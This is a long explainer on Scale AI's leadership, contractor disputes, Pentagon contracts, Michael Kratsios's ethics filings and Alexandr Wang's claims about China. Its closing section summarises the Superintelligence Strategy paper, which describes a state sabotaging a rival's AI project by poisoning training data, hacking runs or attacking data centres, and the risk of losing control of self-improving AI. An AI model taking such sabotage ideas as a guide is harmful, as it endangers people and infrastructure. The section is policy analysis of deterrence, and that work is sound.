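# The leadership of Scale AI, from its founding in 2016 to Meta's stake and after

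## Who founded Scale AI, and how did Alexandr Wang come to run it?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. It also tests AI models, and it builds AI systems for companies and governments. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016, when Wang was 19. Wang ran it until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company and hired him. Francis deSouza, a former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, has been chief executive since 10 August 2026. According to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026), his hiring signals that the firm now sees itself more as an enterprise AI company than as a data company.

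Scale AI makes its money from two businesses. The frontier data business sells training data and related services to developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The applications business sells custom AI systems to companies and governments. Wang built the company on data, much of which people make by hand.

### Labels and rankings

Data labelling means having people mark up images, text or other data so that a model can learn from it. For example, in a street photograph from a self-driving car's camera, a worker draws a box around each pedestrian, cyclist and parked van, and picks a name for each from a list. The worker also labels a plastic bag blowing across the road, because a model that confuses bags with pedestrians could make the car brake needlessly or, far worse, fail to brake for a person. After training on enough labelled pictures, the model can find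 and name the objects in streets it has never seen.

Boxes can be inaccurate, so engineers need a way to score them. *Scale AI* (Sawhney, Maini and Schultz, 2025), a profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes a standard measure called intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a model's box and the correct box each cover 100 square pixels and share 80 of them. Together they cover 120, so the score is 80/120, or about 0.67. A customer who required a score of at least 0.8 would send the model back for more training. Scale also uses software for some of the labelling. Software labels familiar objects quickly but does poorly with unusual ones, so a common arrangement is to have it label most of the data while people check and correct the results.

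Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. For example, a chatbot writes two answers to a request to explain mortgages to a ten-year-old. Both are accurate, but one is full of jargon, so a worker ranks the clearer one higher. Developers typically use many thousands of such rankings to train a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model.

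RTÉ reported that Scale set up subsidiary platforms, including Remotasks and Outlier, to recruit and manage the gig workers who do this. Remotasks developed around images for cars, and Outlier serves the chatbot developers. Published counts of the workforce vary widely. A lawyer suing the company estimated about 60,000 people in 2025. Sawhney and colleagues give 240,000, spread across Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Reuters put the number on Outlier alone at more than 900,000 in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). These figures probably count different things, such as everyone who ever signed up and everyone working in a given month.

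### From Quora to Y Combinator

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the laboratory that had developed the first atomic bombs. He competed in national mathematics contests at school and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after one year. Guo had already left Carnegie Mellon University on a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people $100,000 to drop out and start a business. Her first company ran into legal trouble over selling food from non-commercial kitchens, and failed. She then worked at Snap, as its first female designer, and at the question-and-answer site Quora, where she met Wang.

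Wang tends to explain Scale with a story about a fridge. He told The Business of Business in 2021 that, as a student, he wanted to put a camera in his fridge to tell him when to buy groceries, but found he had no data to train it on. He said hundreds of brilliant people around him were studying AI but nobody was building anything with it, and he concluded that data was the bottleneck.

Goldman and Garfinkle (2025), in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet*, a long profile for Fortune, report that the pair originally planned to build technology for a doctors' concierge service. In the summer of 2016 they took the idea to Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives young companies a little money and several months of coaching. Jared Friedman, the partner who looked after them there, recalls that they "spent most of the first summer just figuring out what to build". They worked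 in a Silicon Valley pool house and slept on air mattresses (Goldman, 2025). The fridge may well have existed, but founders who had already decided that data was the great bottleneck would hardly have arrived with a product for doctors. Wang probably saw the significance of the fridge only later.

Accounts differ on which Y Combinator batch Scale AI joined. Y Combinator's own entry, *Scale AI*, lists Summer 2016, while some accounts place the company in the winter batch and The Business of Business places it in a spring one.

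Makers of self-driving cars were the customers who decided Scale's direction. Many well-funded start-ups were entering the field, and all of them needed people to label images. Scale had $120,000 in seed funding and a working demonstration. Wang has described going "booth to booth" with a laptop at a computer vision conference, showing the demonstration to anyone who would look.

### Two accounts of the split

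Guo was the first chief executive. How Wang replaced her depends on who is talking.

A source familiar with the matter told Goldman and Garfinkle that Guo had recruited Wang, and that the two could not get along once the company grew. Each thought the other was doing a bad job. The board sided with Wang, who became chief executive, and Guo left in 2018.

Guo says she willingly agreed to Wang taking over. She told Fortune by email that he proposed it after the Series A, a start-up's first big round of venture capital, because he thought "he'd be better as the face of an API company". (An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send work directly to Scale's.) "I wasn't title-centric and was fine with it," she wrote. She has said elsewhere of her departure that there was a "division in culture and ambition alignment", which is closer to the source's account than her email is.

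The two accounts are mostly compatible. Guo's email concerns the title, while the source's account also covers her exit, and a founder may well agree to give up a title when she can see what the board is likely to decide. But the source is anonymous, so readers can't tell whose side the source is on, and Guo has her own reasons to prefer a gentle account. The order of events is fairly certain, but how the people involved felt about them is not.

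Guo later started a venture capital firm, Backend Capital. She kept a stake in Scale, and the Meta deal reportedly brought her $750 million. *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* (Paoli, 2025) calls her Wang's estranged business partner, and Guo declined to tell Fortune how the two get on now.

### From cars to chatbots

Under Wang, Scale's valuation passed $1 billion in August 2019, when Peter Thiel's Founders Fund invested $100 million. By early 2021 the company was valued at $3.5 billion, had about 300 employees, and had just broken even for the first time. Another funding round that year raised the valuation to $7.3 billion and briefly made Wang, at 24, the world's youngest self-made billionaire.

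Scale had also entered a different market by then. In 2019 it had worked with OpenAI on some of the earliest experiments with RLHF, three years before ChatGPT came out. The OpenAI team on that project later left to found Anthropic, and Scale kept working with both companies. Scale hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and laid off 20% of its staff in January 2023, just as the chatbot boom was starting. In a Forbes profile a few months later, *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, Cai (2023) considered the company well placed to profit from that boom unless a rival could do the same work better or more cheaply.

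Language models also required more skilled workers, because judging an answer about drug doses takes medical training, while almost anyone can draw a box around a van. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale gradually took on better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. But OpenAI increasingly turned to other suppliers, including Mercor, a younger company that finds experts for AI developers.

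In May 2024 Scale raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion, with Amazon, Meta and Nvidia among the backers. Goldman (2024), in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*, reported that Wang expected strong revenue growth and a profit by the end of the year. The growth came, but any profit had ended by July 2025, when Scale said that it was not profitable.

Scale told Forbes that its revenue was $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts total revenue since the company's founding at $2.5 billion, which leaves less than about $700 million for 2016 through 2023. Sawhney and colleagues cite an unverified estimate that Scale's annual run rate was $760 million in 2023 and $1.5 billion in 2024. A run rate projects a recent month or quarter over a full year, so it can exceed a growing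 company's actual sales, but the gap here is large enough to make the estimate hard to believe. The company's own figures are safer, though Scale is private and does not have to publish accounts.

This growth depended on a promise of neutrality. A developer who orders training data shows the supplier what its next model is supposed to be good at, and few developers would want a competitor to know that. Wang said that Scale built no leading language model of its own and favoured no customer. "We're both neutral across the entire ecosystem," he told Fortune. He also said that nearly every major language model was built on Scale's data, which only the labs could confirm. The neutrality was slightly strained even then, because Meta, a customer since 2019, bought half a million shares in the 2024 round. Rival labs evidently accepted this, since OpenAI and Google were still customers when Meta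 made its far larger purchase a year later. News reports then said that both were planning to leave.

### How Wang ran the company

The company motto was "Ambition shapes reality", and former employees say Wang, the chief executive, took it literally. He helped with customer accounts himself, working on technical problems and negotiating with the customer's senior people. One former manager told Goldman and Garfinkle about daily two-hour meetings in which the staff went through every account. Not everyone enjoyed them, the manager said, though "in retrospect it forced everyone to be very rigorous". Jared Friedman says Wang hired exceptional mathematics and computer science students like himself and built an intense culture around them.

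Wang never presented himself as a researcher. On a 2023 podcast he argued for "a huge premium to naivete", meaning that newcomers to an industry get things done partly because they do not know what is supposed to be hard. He was also very well connected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and once Wang's roommate, jokingly told him to tone down the networking, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). Wang's standing was high enough that when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, he was quietly approached about becoming interim chief executive, even though he ran a supplier and had never led a research lab. He declined.

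Much of this portrait comes from investors and former colleagues who admire Wang. Contractors saw little of the rigour, if their lawsuits are right.

There is less information about the executives around Wang. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, joined in 2021 as managing director and head of strategy and worked on the government side. Jason Droege, who had worked at Uber, the Taser maker Axon and the venture firm Benchmark, joined as chief strategy officer in August 2024 and became interim chief executive when Wang left. Komo's *Who are Scale AI's decision-makers?*, a business directory entry, lists Dennis Cinelli as finance chief but gives no dates, and it is weak evidence on its own.

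### The contractors

Scale treats most of the people who label its data as independent contractors. In California, employees are entitled to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of work expenses, but contractors are not. Scale's main product is human labour, so its costs depend heavily on how it classifies these workers.

In 2024 the US Department of Labor began investigating whether Scale was complying with the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum pay and overtime. The department closed the investigation in May 2025 (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*, Reuters), and Scale said it was "pleased with the update". Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* links the closure to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. Neither outlet reports a finding, so the closure doesn't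 show whether Scale complied with the law.

Steve McKinney, a former contractor, filed a proposed class action in San Francisco in December 2024 and named Wang among the defendants. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) summarised his allegations that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to cut or refuse pay. He also alleged that software took screenshots of workers' computers and that pay dropped when a task ran past Scale's time estimate. According to the complaint covered in Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), workers had too little time even for safety data, such as model answers to questions about self-harm. A second worker brought a similar wage case in January 2025.

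California law gave McKinney a strong hand. Its "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- the worker is free of the company's control;
- the work falls outside the company's usual business;
- the worker runs an independent trade of the same kind.

The second condition is the awkward one for Scale, since labelling data is its usual business.

No court has decided the point, and Scale denied liability. The parties settled for $12.5 million, and the San Francisco court gave preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents workers and is looking for more such clients, so its view that the sum shows how weak Scale's position was deserves less weight. The fund covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December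 2020 and 28 February 2026.

In a separate case, Schuster v. Scale AI, contractors say they had to hold long conversations with AI models about suicide, child abuse and violence, with too little warning or support, and that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress as a result. The case was still pending in federal court when Workforce Bulletin, an employment lawyers' blog, described it. Chloe Agape filed another pay suit in May 2025, on the day the federal inquiry ended. She had moved from contractor to hourly employee to salaried employee while doing much the same work, and she alleges she was underpaid throughout. Scale responded to the cases by saying that feedback from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive" and that it would "vigorously defend" itself against inaccurate claims.

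In the latest dispute, over surveillance, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on 27 October 2026, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of 3 November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

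## How did Scale become a government contractor, and who led that work?

Scale's first big military customer wanted labelled data, much as the makers of self-driving cars did. In September 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory hired Scale to find better ways of producing labelled datasets for military AI. Scale was the only bidder. Edwards (2020) reported for the trade site GovConWire that the contract was worth about $91 million over nearly four years, with $16.5 million committed at signing. Federal Compass' *Defense Award*, an entry in a contracting database, gives the same figure for Scale's federal awards that year, so the Army was probably its only sizeable federal customer.

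One of the laboratory's interests is "aided target recognition", software that points out possible targets to a soldier. *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025), a post for Scale, quotes Shuowen Hu, an engineer at the laboratory, on why fast and accurate labelling matters for training and testing such software.

The Army committed more than it first planned. HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, a contract record on a federal spending tracker, lists a total of $105.6 million when the work ended in September 2024. That is about $26 million a year, or roughly 3% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

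### Why a ceiling is not revenue

Scale's later government deals have much larger dollar figures, but most of these are ceilings, meaning the most that agencies may order under an agreement. Obligations, the money the government has legally committed to orders, can be far lower. The government normally pays this money as the work gets done, so obligations are the closest public figure to what a contractor receives.

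In January 2022 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, chose Scale as a supplier of AI testing. Scale AI announced that it had become a "government-wide AI partner" under an agreement with a $249 million ceiling. A few weeks later DataRobot (2022), another AI company, announced that it had also been selected, with the same figure. Agencies could choose among several suppliers, and none had to buy from Scale. By April 2025 they had committed no money through Scale's agreement, according to HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*.

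Scale AI's *Contracts* page lists several other arrangements of this kind. For example, civilian agencies can order through a purchasing scheme that NASA runs for the whole government, and Pentagon officials can buy products from an online marketplace of pitch videos without holding another competition. A listing makes a sale easier but doesn't mean that anyone has bought anything.

### Donovan and Defense Llama

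In May 2023 Scale announced Donovan, a language-model platform for military and intelligence staff. Its first customer was the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Scale described the launch as the first deployment of a large language model on a classified government network, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*.

Donovan is meant for people with too much to read. An intelligence analyst with several hundred reports on a port, for example, might want to know which ships have changed their routine. The analyst asks in ordinary English, and the software searches the reports and drafts an answer. Scale also used RLHF to keep adjusting Donovan to its users' needs.

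Unlike the Army labelling contract, this business involved selling software that soldiers would use themselves, and somebody had to find out whether such software was reliable. In February 2024 Scale AI said it would build tests of language models for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The tests would use military tasks and give staff feedback on how well a model performed. Scale was thus helping to design the Pentagon's tests for a type of product it also sold, which was awkward even if the tests were good.

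In November 2024, well before Meta bought its stake, Scale introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model that Scale had spent a year adapting for work such as combat planning and intelligence. DefenseScoop (2024), which saw a live demonstration, reported that military and national security staff were already trying the model on classified systems.

### Thunderforge

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for military planning. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which direct US forces in those regions.

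According to Defense One (2025), planners would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a region and assess strategy. Scale leads the work and brings in two partners. Anduril, a defence technology company, supplies Lattice, which combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft supplies language models.

In an invented example, a storm closes a port and planners must find another way to supply troops on several islands. Lattice helps show what is where. Language models read the orders and stock reports and draft options, such as sending fuel by air or through a smaller harbour. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, simulate each option. One run might show that the smaller harbour works well until an enemy attacks the only road out of it. The planners change the plan or question the assumptions, run the simulation again, and take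 the best options to their commander. The example follows the announcement quoted by MeriTalk, in which agents simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action".

Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) promised "careful human supervision" of AI in large military applications. A person would still choose the plan, but the phrase doesn't specify which steps a person must approve, and the early ones matter. A commander who picks among three options can't easily tell whether the software missed a better fourth one, or whether all three rest on the same inaccurate inventory report. Effective supervision requires that staff have a chance to check for such problems, and a tool bought for speed tends to reduce that chance.

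The Pentagon didn't disclose the contract's value. Wang told The Washington Times (2025) that Scale would transform the way the military operates. Thunderforge was a prototype with no results when it launched, so it is mainly evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from Scale.

### Government work after Wang

Three months later Wang left for Meta. The government contracts kept coming.

In August 2025 the Army Research Laboratory signed a new five-year agreement with Scale for AI research. HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011* lists 11 bids, so Scale had much more competition than in 2020. In September the CDAO signed a five-year agreement with a $100 million ceiling. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported that the first project was a $40.7 million commitment to prepare the Pentagon's data for AI. Scale was presenting itself as a software company by then, but the largest order it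 could cite was still for data.

The CDAO agreement is an "other transaction", a deal that lets the Pentagon avoid many of its usual purchasing rules. Kathryn Harris, Scale's head of defence, explained how it works in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (May 2026). Suppose a Navy office wants Scale to label radar images. It sends the money to a central contracting office and starts its own project without a new competition, at prices Scale and the Pentagon have already agreed. The CDAO pays part of the bill. Harris names the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers, which can use Scale's products on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

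That post announced a fivefold increase in the ceiling, eight months after the original award. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) reported Scale's explanation that demand had outgrown the first limit. The increase did not itself place any orders, although headlines called it a $500 million deal.

| Date | Customer and purpose | Ceiling | Known commitments | Source |
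|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Army Research Laboratory: labelled datasets | $110.2 million, after changes | $105.6 million by October 2024 | HigherGov |
| January 2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center: AI testing | $249 million, several suppliers | None through Scale by April 2025 | HigherGov |
| November 2024 | Defense Information Systems Agency: Project Ascend prototype | $1.3 million | $1 million | Federal Compass |
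| March 2025 | Defense Innovation Unit: Thunderforge | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Defense One |
| August 2025 | Army Research Laboratory: AI research | $99.5 million | $2.3 million by September 2025 | HigherGov |
| September 2025 | CDAO: any Scale product or service | $100 million, then $500 million from May 2026 | $40.7 million for the first project | Axios; Harris |

The ceilings in the table add up to about $960 million and the known commitments to about $150 million. The second figure is probably too low by now. If demand did exceed $100 million by May 2026, Pentagon offices must have placed or planned orders well beyond the first project. Even so, adding up the headline figures would greatly overstate the size of this business.

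Scale also lost a bid for a large contract in data labelling, its original business. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, gave its largest data-labelling contract so far to Enabled Intelligence, a smaller company founded in 2020. The contract was worth up to $708 million over seven years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). It's hard to say whether Wang's departure contributed to the loss.

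That same September, Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, told an Axios conference that Scale was moving beyond data labelling into applications and services, with a focus on government. He said the applications business brought in $200 million to $300 million, a figure that includes companies as well as governments, and that Scale had grown every month since the Meta deal (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*). He had an incentive to describe the business favourably, since Scale had laid off staff in July and some large customers were reportedly pulling back.

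On the evidence so far, Scale's government business seems to have survived Wang's exit without much trouble. The 2025 awards are weak evidence of this because they built on earlier work. The Army had been a customer for five years, and Scale had been making prototypes for the CDAO since early 2023. The 2026 increase is stronger evidence, since it came almost a year after Wang left and followed new orders from several services. My reading would be too generous if those orders turned out to be small.

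Meta's stake probably worried the Pentagon less than it worried OpenAI and Google, because the Pentagon doesn't build rival chatbots.

### Other governments

Scale also sells to governments outside the United States, mostly for office work. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post from Scale's global public-sector team, Mohamed says the company's approach draws on "dozens of production deployments" across countries. Typical tasks include checking a permit application against national regulations and drafting a briefing in a ministry's own format.

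Mohamed argues that the choice of model matters less than officials think, because models change every few months. Most of the work is connecting the model to the agency's records and testing the results. Before building a system, Scale and the agency collect typical, difficult and unusual cases and agree on how to grade the answers. They then rerun the whole test after every change. Mohamed says that rewriting the model's instructions typically raises the score from about 70% to the high 80s or low 90s. Perhaps one answer in ten would still be wrong, which could mean many wrongly refused permits. Scale says its rule is that people make the final decision on permits, approvals and entitlements.

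### The executives

Michael Kratsios, who was at Scale from 2021 to January 2025, oversaw its public-sector business and its sales to companies. Dan Tadross, a Marine Corps reservist, was head of federal delivery by November 2024, when he presented Defense Llama to reporters. By May 2026 Tadross was running the whole public-sector business and Harris was head of defence. Tadross told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Both men were already working on government business when Francis deSouza, the current chief executive, arrived in August 2026.

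Kratsios is by far the best known of them. He studied politics at Princeton and then worked for Peter Thiel's investment firms, becoming chief of staff at Thiel Capital. He joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer of the United States, and the Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer in 2019. In that job he led the first Trump administration's AI policy. From July 2020 he was also acting under secretary of defence for research and engineering, with a budget of more than $60 billion. His organisation included the Defense Innovation Unit, which later chose Scale for Thunderforge.

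Kratsios joined Scale in March 2021, about two months after the first Trump administration ended. In the CV he gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, he wrote that he had led business strategy and global affairs and had managed Scale's expansion abroad and its dealings with governments and policymakers. This was an operating job with real authority, though he held several part-time posts elsewhere for some of that period.

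In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Kratsios what he had done to make sure that Scale paid its data workers fairly and protected them from traumatic material. He answered that he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with them. That is believable as a description of his duties, especially since Scale uses specially trained staff in St. Louis to label military data, but it is a less satisfying answer from the head of strategy at a company whose main product was those workers' labour. Kratsios also told the committee that he was a defendant in a proposed class action over contractors' status, filed on 10 December 2024, which is almost certainly the McKinney case.

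He also wrote "None" when the committee asked about anything he had done in the past ten years to influence legislation or public policy, directly or indirectly. Yet he had testified on AI to a House subcommittee in 2023, published articles urging tougher policies on Chinese technology, and listed policymakers among his contacts at Scale. He disclosed all of this elsewhere in the same papers, so he probably took the question to mean paid lobbying.

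### What Kratsios owned and promised to sell

President Trump nominated Kratsios in 2025 to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Kratsios took office that March. His financial disclosure as a nominee, reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, lists $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale. He held vested stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million, and shares in the same range. He also reported capital gains of $1 million to $5 million on the shares, which suggests he had already sold some.

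Kratsios told the committee that, if confirmed, he would sell his Scale shares and options and stay out of government matters as his ethics agreement required. He appears to have sold the shares and options. His *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026) lists neither, and the cash in his main bank account had risen from the $1 million to $5 million band to the $5 million to $25 million band. The Office of Government Ethics certified the report in July 2026.

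Neither disclosure gives the date or price of a sale. The date could matter a lot because Meta's purchase in June 2025 implied a value of about $29 billion for Scale, roughly double the 2024 figure. If Kratsios sold in the spring, he missed that increase, but if he still held shares in June, his stake rose in value while he was a senior official.

The filings also give conflicting dates for when he left Scale. He gave the date as 17 January 2024 in his Senate answers and as 17 January 2021 in notes to both disclosures. The correct date must be January 2025, which appears in the disclosures' lists of positions. The 2026 report also includes $21,953 of Scale pay, which fits a few weeks' work that month.

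### The revolving door

*AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, argues that Kratsios may favour a past or future employer because he has moved between government and a contractor. It notes that Scale spent $340,000 on lobbying in 2021, $1.17 million in 2022 and $860,000 in each of the next two years, much of it on the annual defence bill. It also counts seven Pentagon contracts for Scale in the second Trump administration, worth $12.3 million. That total is lower than the value of the CDAO's first project alone, probably because it leaves out other transaction agreements.

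The Army signed the 2020 contract while Kratsios was in charge of Pentagon research, and he joined Scale six months later. That timing could also look suspicious, but I know of no evidence that he had any part in the award, which was tiny compared with his $60 billion budget.

Kratsios's reply to such worries is that government needs people who know the industry. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that his years at Scale would help him to "bridge the gap between government and industry". In the committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, praised his record. Kratsios's argument has some merit, because an official who has sold AI to the Pentagon knows where purchasing stalls, and OSTP doesn't award the Pentagon's contracts.

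Ethics agreements mostly deal with narrower conflicts. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics published one for another OSTP nominee that bars involvement in matters where a named company is a party, such as a contract or a lawsuit. A similar rule would keep Kratsios away from a decision about Scale's contract, but he could still shape policy for the whole industry. He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for government to adopt AI faster, and both Scale and its competitors stand to gain from it. I think his influence over policy is a stronger objection than any suspicion about a particular contract, and selling his shares only partly addresses it.

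## What did Scale's leaders say about China, regulation and AI safety testing?

Wang, Scale's main voice in Washington, made much the same case there from 2023 to 2025. He said that China was treating AI as a contest for military and economic power, and that the United States could lose unless its government bought and used AI much faster.

### The case on China

In July 2023, Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools, and that "AI is China's Apollo project", according to TIME. He also compared the impact of AI to that of nuclear weapons, according to *AI*, a report on the hearing by AFCEA, a military communications association. The official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023), includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It".

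Wang used the phrase again on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, when Scale took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post addressed to the president, with the words "America must win the AI War". In the letter behind it, which Scale posted online, Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. He also wrote that China's government was spending about ten times as much as the US government on putting AI to use. He gave no source for the ratio, and it doesn't show that the spending gap had grown since 2023, because the earlier figure was about developing AI, not using it.

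In the letter, Wang also urged the government to divide its AI spending more like leading technology companies. He wrote that these companies put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, the methods by which models learn, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. The change would have meant far more public money for data, Scale's main product.

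Wang (2025) gave the fullest version of this comparison in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, his April 2025 statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Using the same three ingredients, he judged that China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were level on algorithms.

Wang thought the American lead in computing power was shrinking. Export controls on chips had helped "for the time being", he said, but Huawei and other Chinese firms were catching up. A month later, in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he played down the importance of chips further (*Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). He said that DeepSeek and Alibaba had matched leading American models with far less computing power. He also said that Huawei's new system had about twice the computing power of Nvidia's best but used five times the electricity, which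 he considered worthwhile for a country that builds power stations as quickly as China does.

Huawei has narrowed the gap less than that comparison suggests. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips in training, but only three to five when a finished model is answering users. Chinese developers still seemed to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

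Wang stressed data most, telling the committee that "the country that wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race". He said China spent billions a year on data prepared for AI, subsidised the work with vouchers and tax breaks, and had announced seven data-labelling bases. The spending estimate was Scale's own, and all of this measures effort rather than the quality of the data, since subsidised bases can still produce many bad labels. He proposed a National AI Data Reserve, a central store where agencies would share government data in a form that AI systems could use.

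The evidence on military adoption was weaker. Wang said the People's Liberation Army had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024, and he repeated the figure at CSIS. But his footnote cites a South China Morning Post article about AI adoption in China's public sector, so the count may include contracts from civilian bodies.

Wang said at CSIS that a narrow lead would matter so much because AI progress compounds. He argued that a country whose systems improve quickly can use them to improve even faster, and that the winner might take everything.

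### DeepSeek's chips

Two days after the advertisement, Wang made his best-known factual claim in a CNBC interview transcribed by GoTranscript. He said his understanding was that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose new model had just surprised the industry, had "about 50,000 H100s". He said the company couldn't talk about them because US export controls barred Nvidia from selling that chip to China.

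The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family of chips, some of which could be sold legally to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first US controls by giving it slower connections to other chips. Gregory Allen, the CSIS analyst who interviewed Wang, told Congress that Chinese companies bought an enormous number of H800s and similar chips before the US government banned those too in October 2023. A weaker model, the H20, was still legal to sell there when Wang spoke.

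About a week later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". Their estimate included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and they said DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. By these estimates, Wang was right about the total but overstated the number of H100s fivefold. *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from Georgetown University's CSET, gives a minimum of 20,000 chips, half of them H100s, but it also relies on Patel, so it isn't independent support.

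Nvidia responded that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules, Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Sherwood News noted in *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* that there were reports of smuggled H100s in China but no evidence that DeepSeek had bought any.

Later official claims gave Wang some support. In February 2026, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, a newer Nvidia chip also banned in China, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official gave no number and wouldn't say how the government knew. For R1, the model Wang was discussing, the evidence points to the H800. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported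 that the chairman of the House China committee cited Nvidia records on tuning R1 for that chip. DeepSeek may well have had banned chips, but the figure of 50,000 H100s still looks wrong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, between the advertisement and the Energy and Commerce hearing, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper with a much less triumphant tone. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and was also an adviser to Scale.

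Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The authors feared that one country might race towards it by letting AI systems take over AI research. That country could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would have reason to sabotage the project first. The authors called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

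*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper co-written by Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, described how China could respond if its spies learned that an American lab was about to hand its research over to AI. China could start covertly, by blackmailing an insider to tamper with the training data or having hackers spoil the training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. American leaders who expected this would have little to gain from starting, and the same logic would restrain China. The paper therefore advised against a US crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which rivals would probably notice and try to stop. It also suggested building data centres far from cities.

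The most serious objection is that nobody may know when to strike. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no government can be sure which training run is the dangerous one. A government might strike early and start a war over an ordinary chatbot, or wait until it is too late.

The authors replied that rivals can see quite a lot. Advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide and slow and expensive to bury, and AI companies are easy to spy on. Governments can also announce in advance which projects they would treat as threats. This is a decent answer where progress depends on new data centres, but it is much weaker where progress comes from a better algorithm, which could make existing chips far more powerful without any change that satellites could detect.

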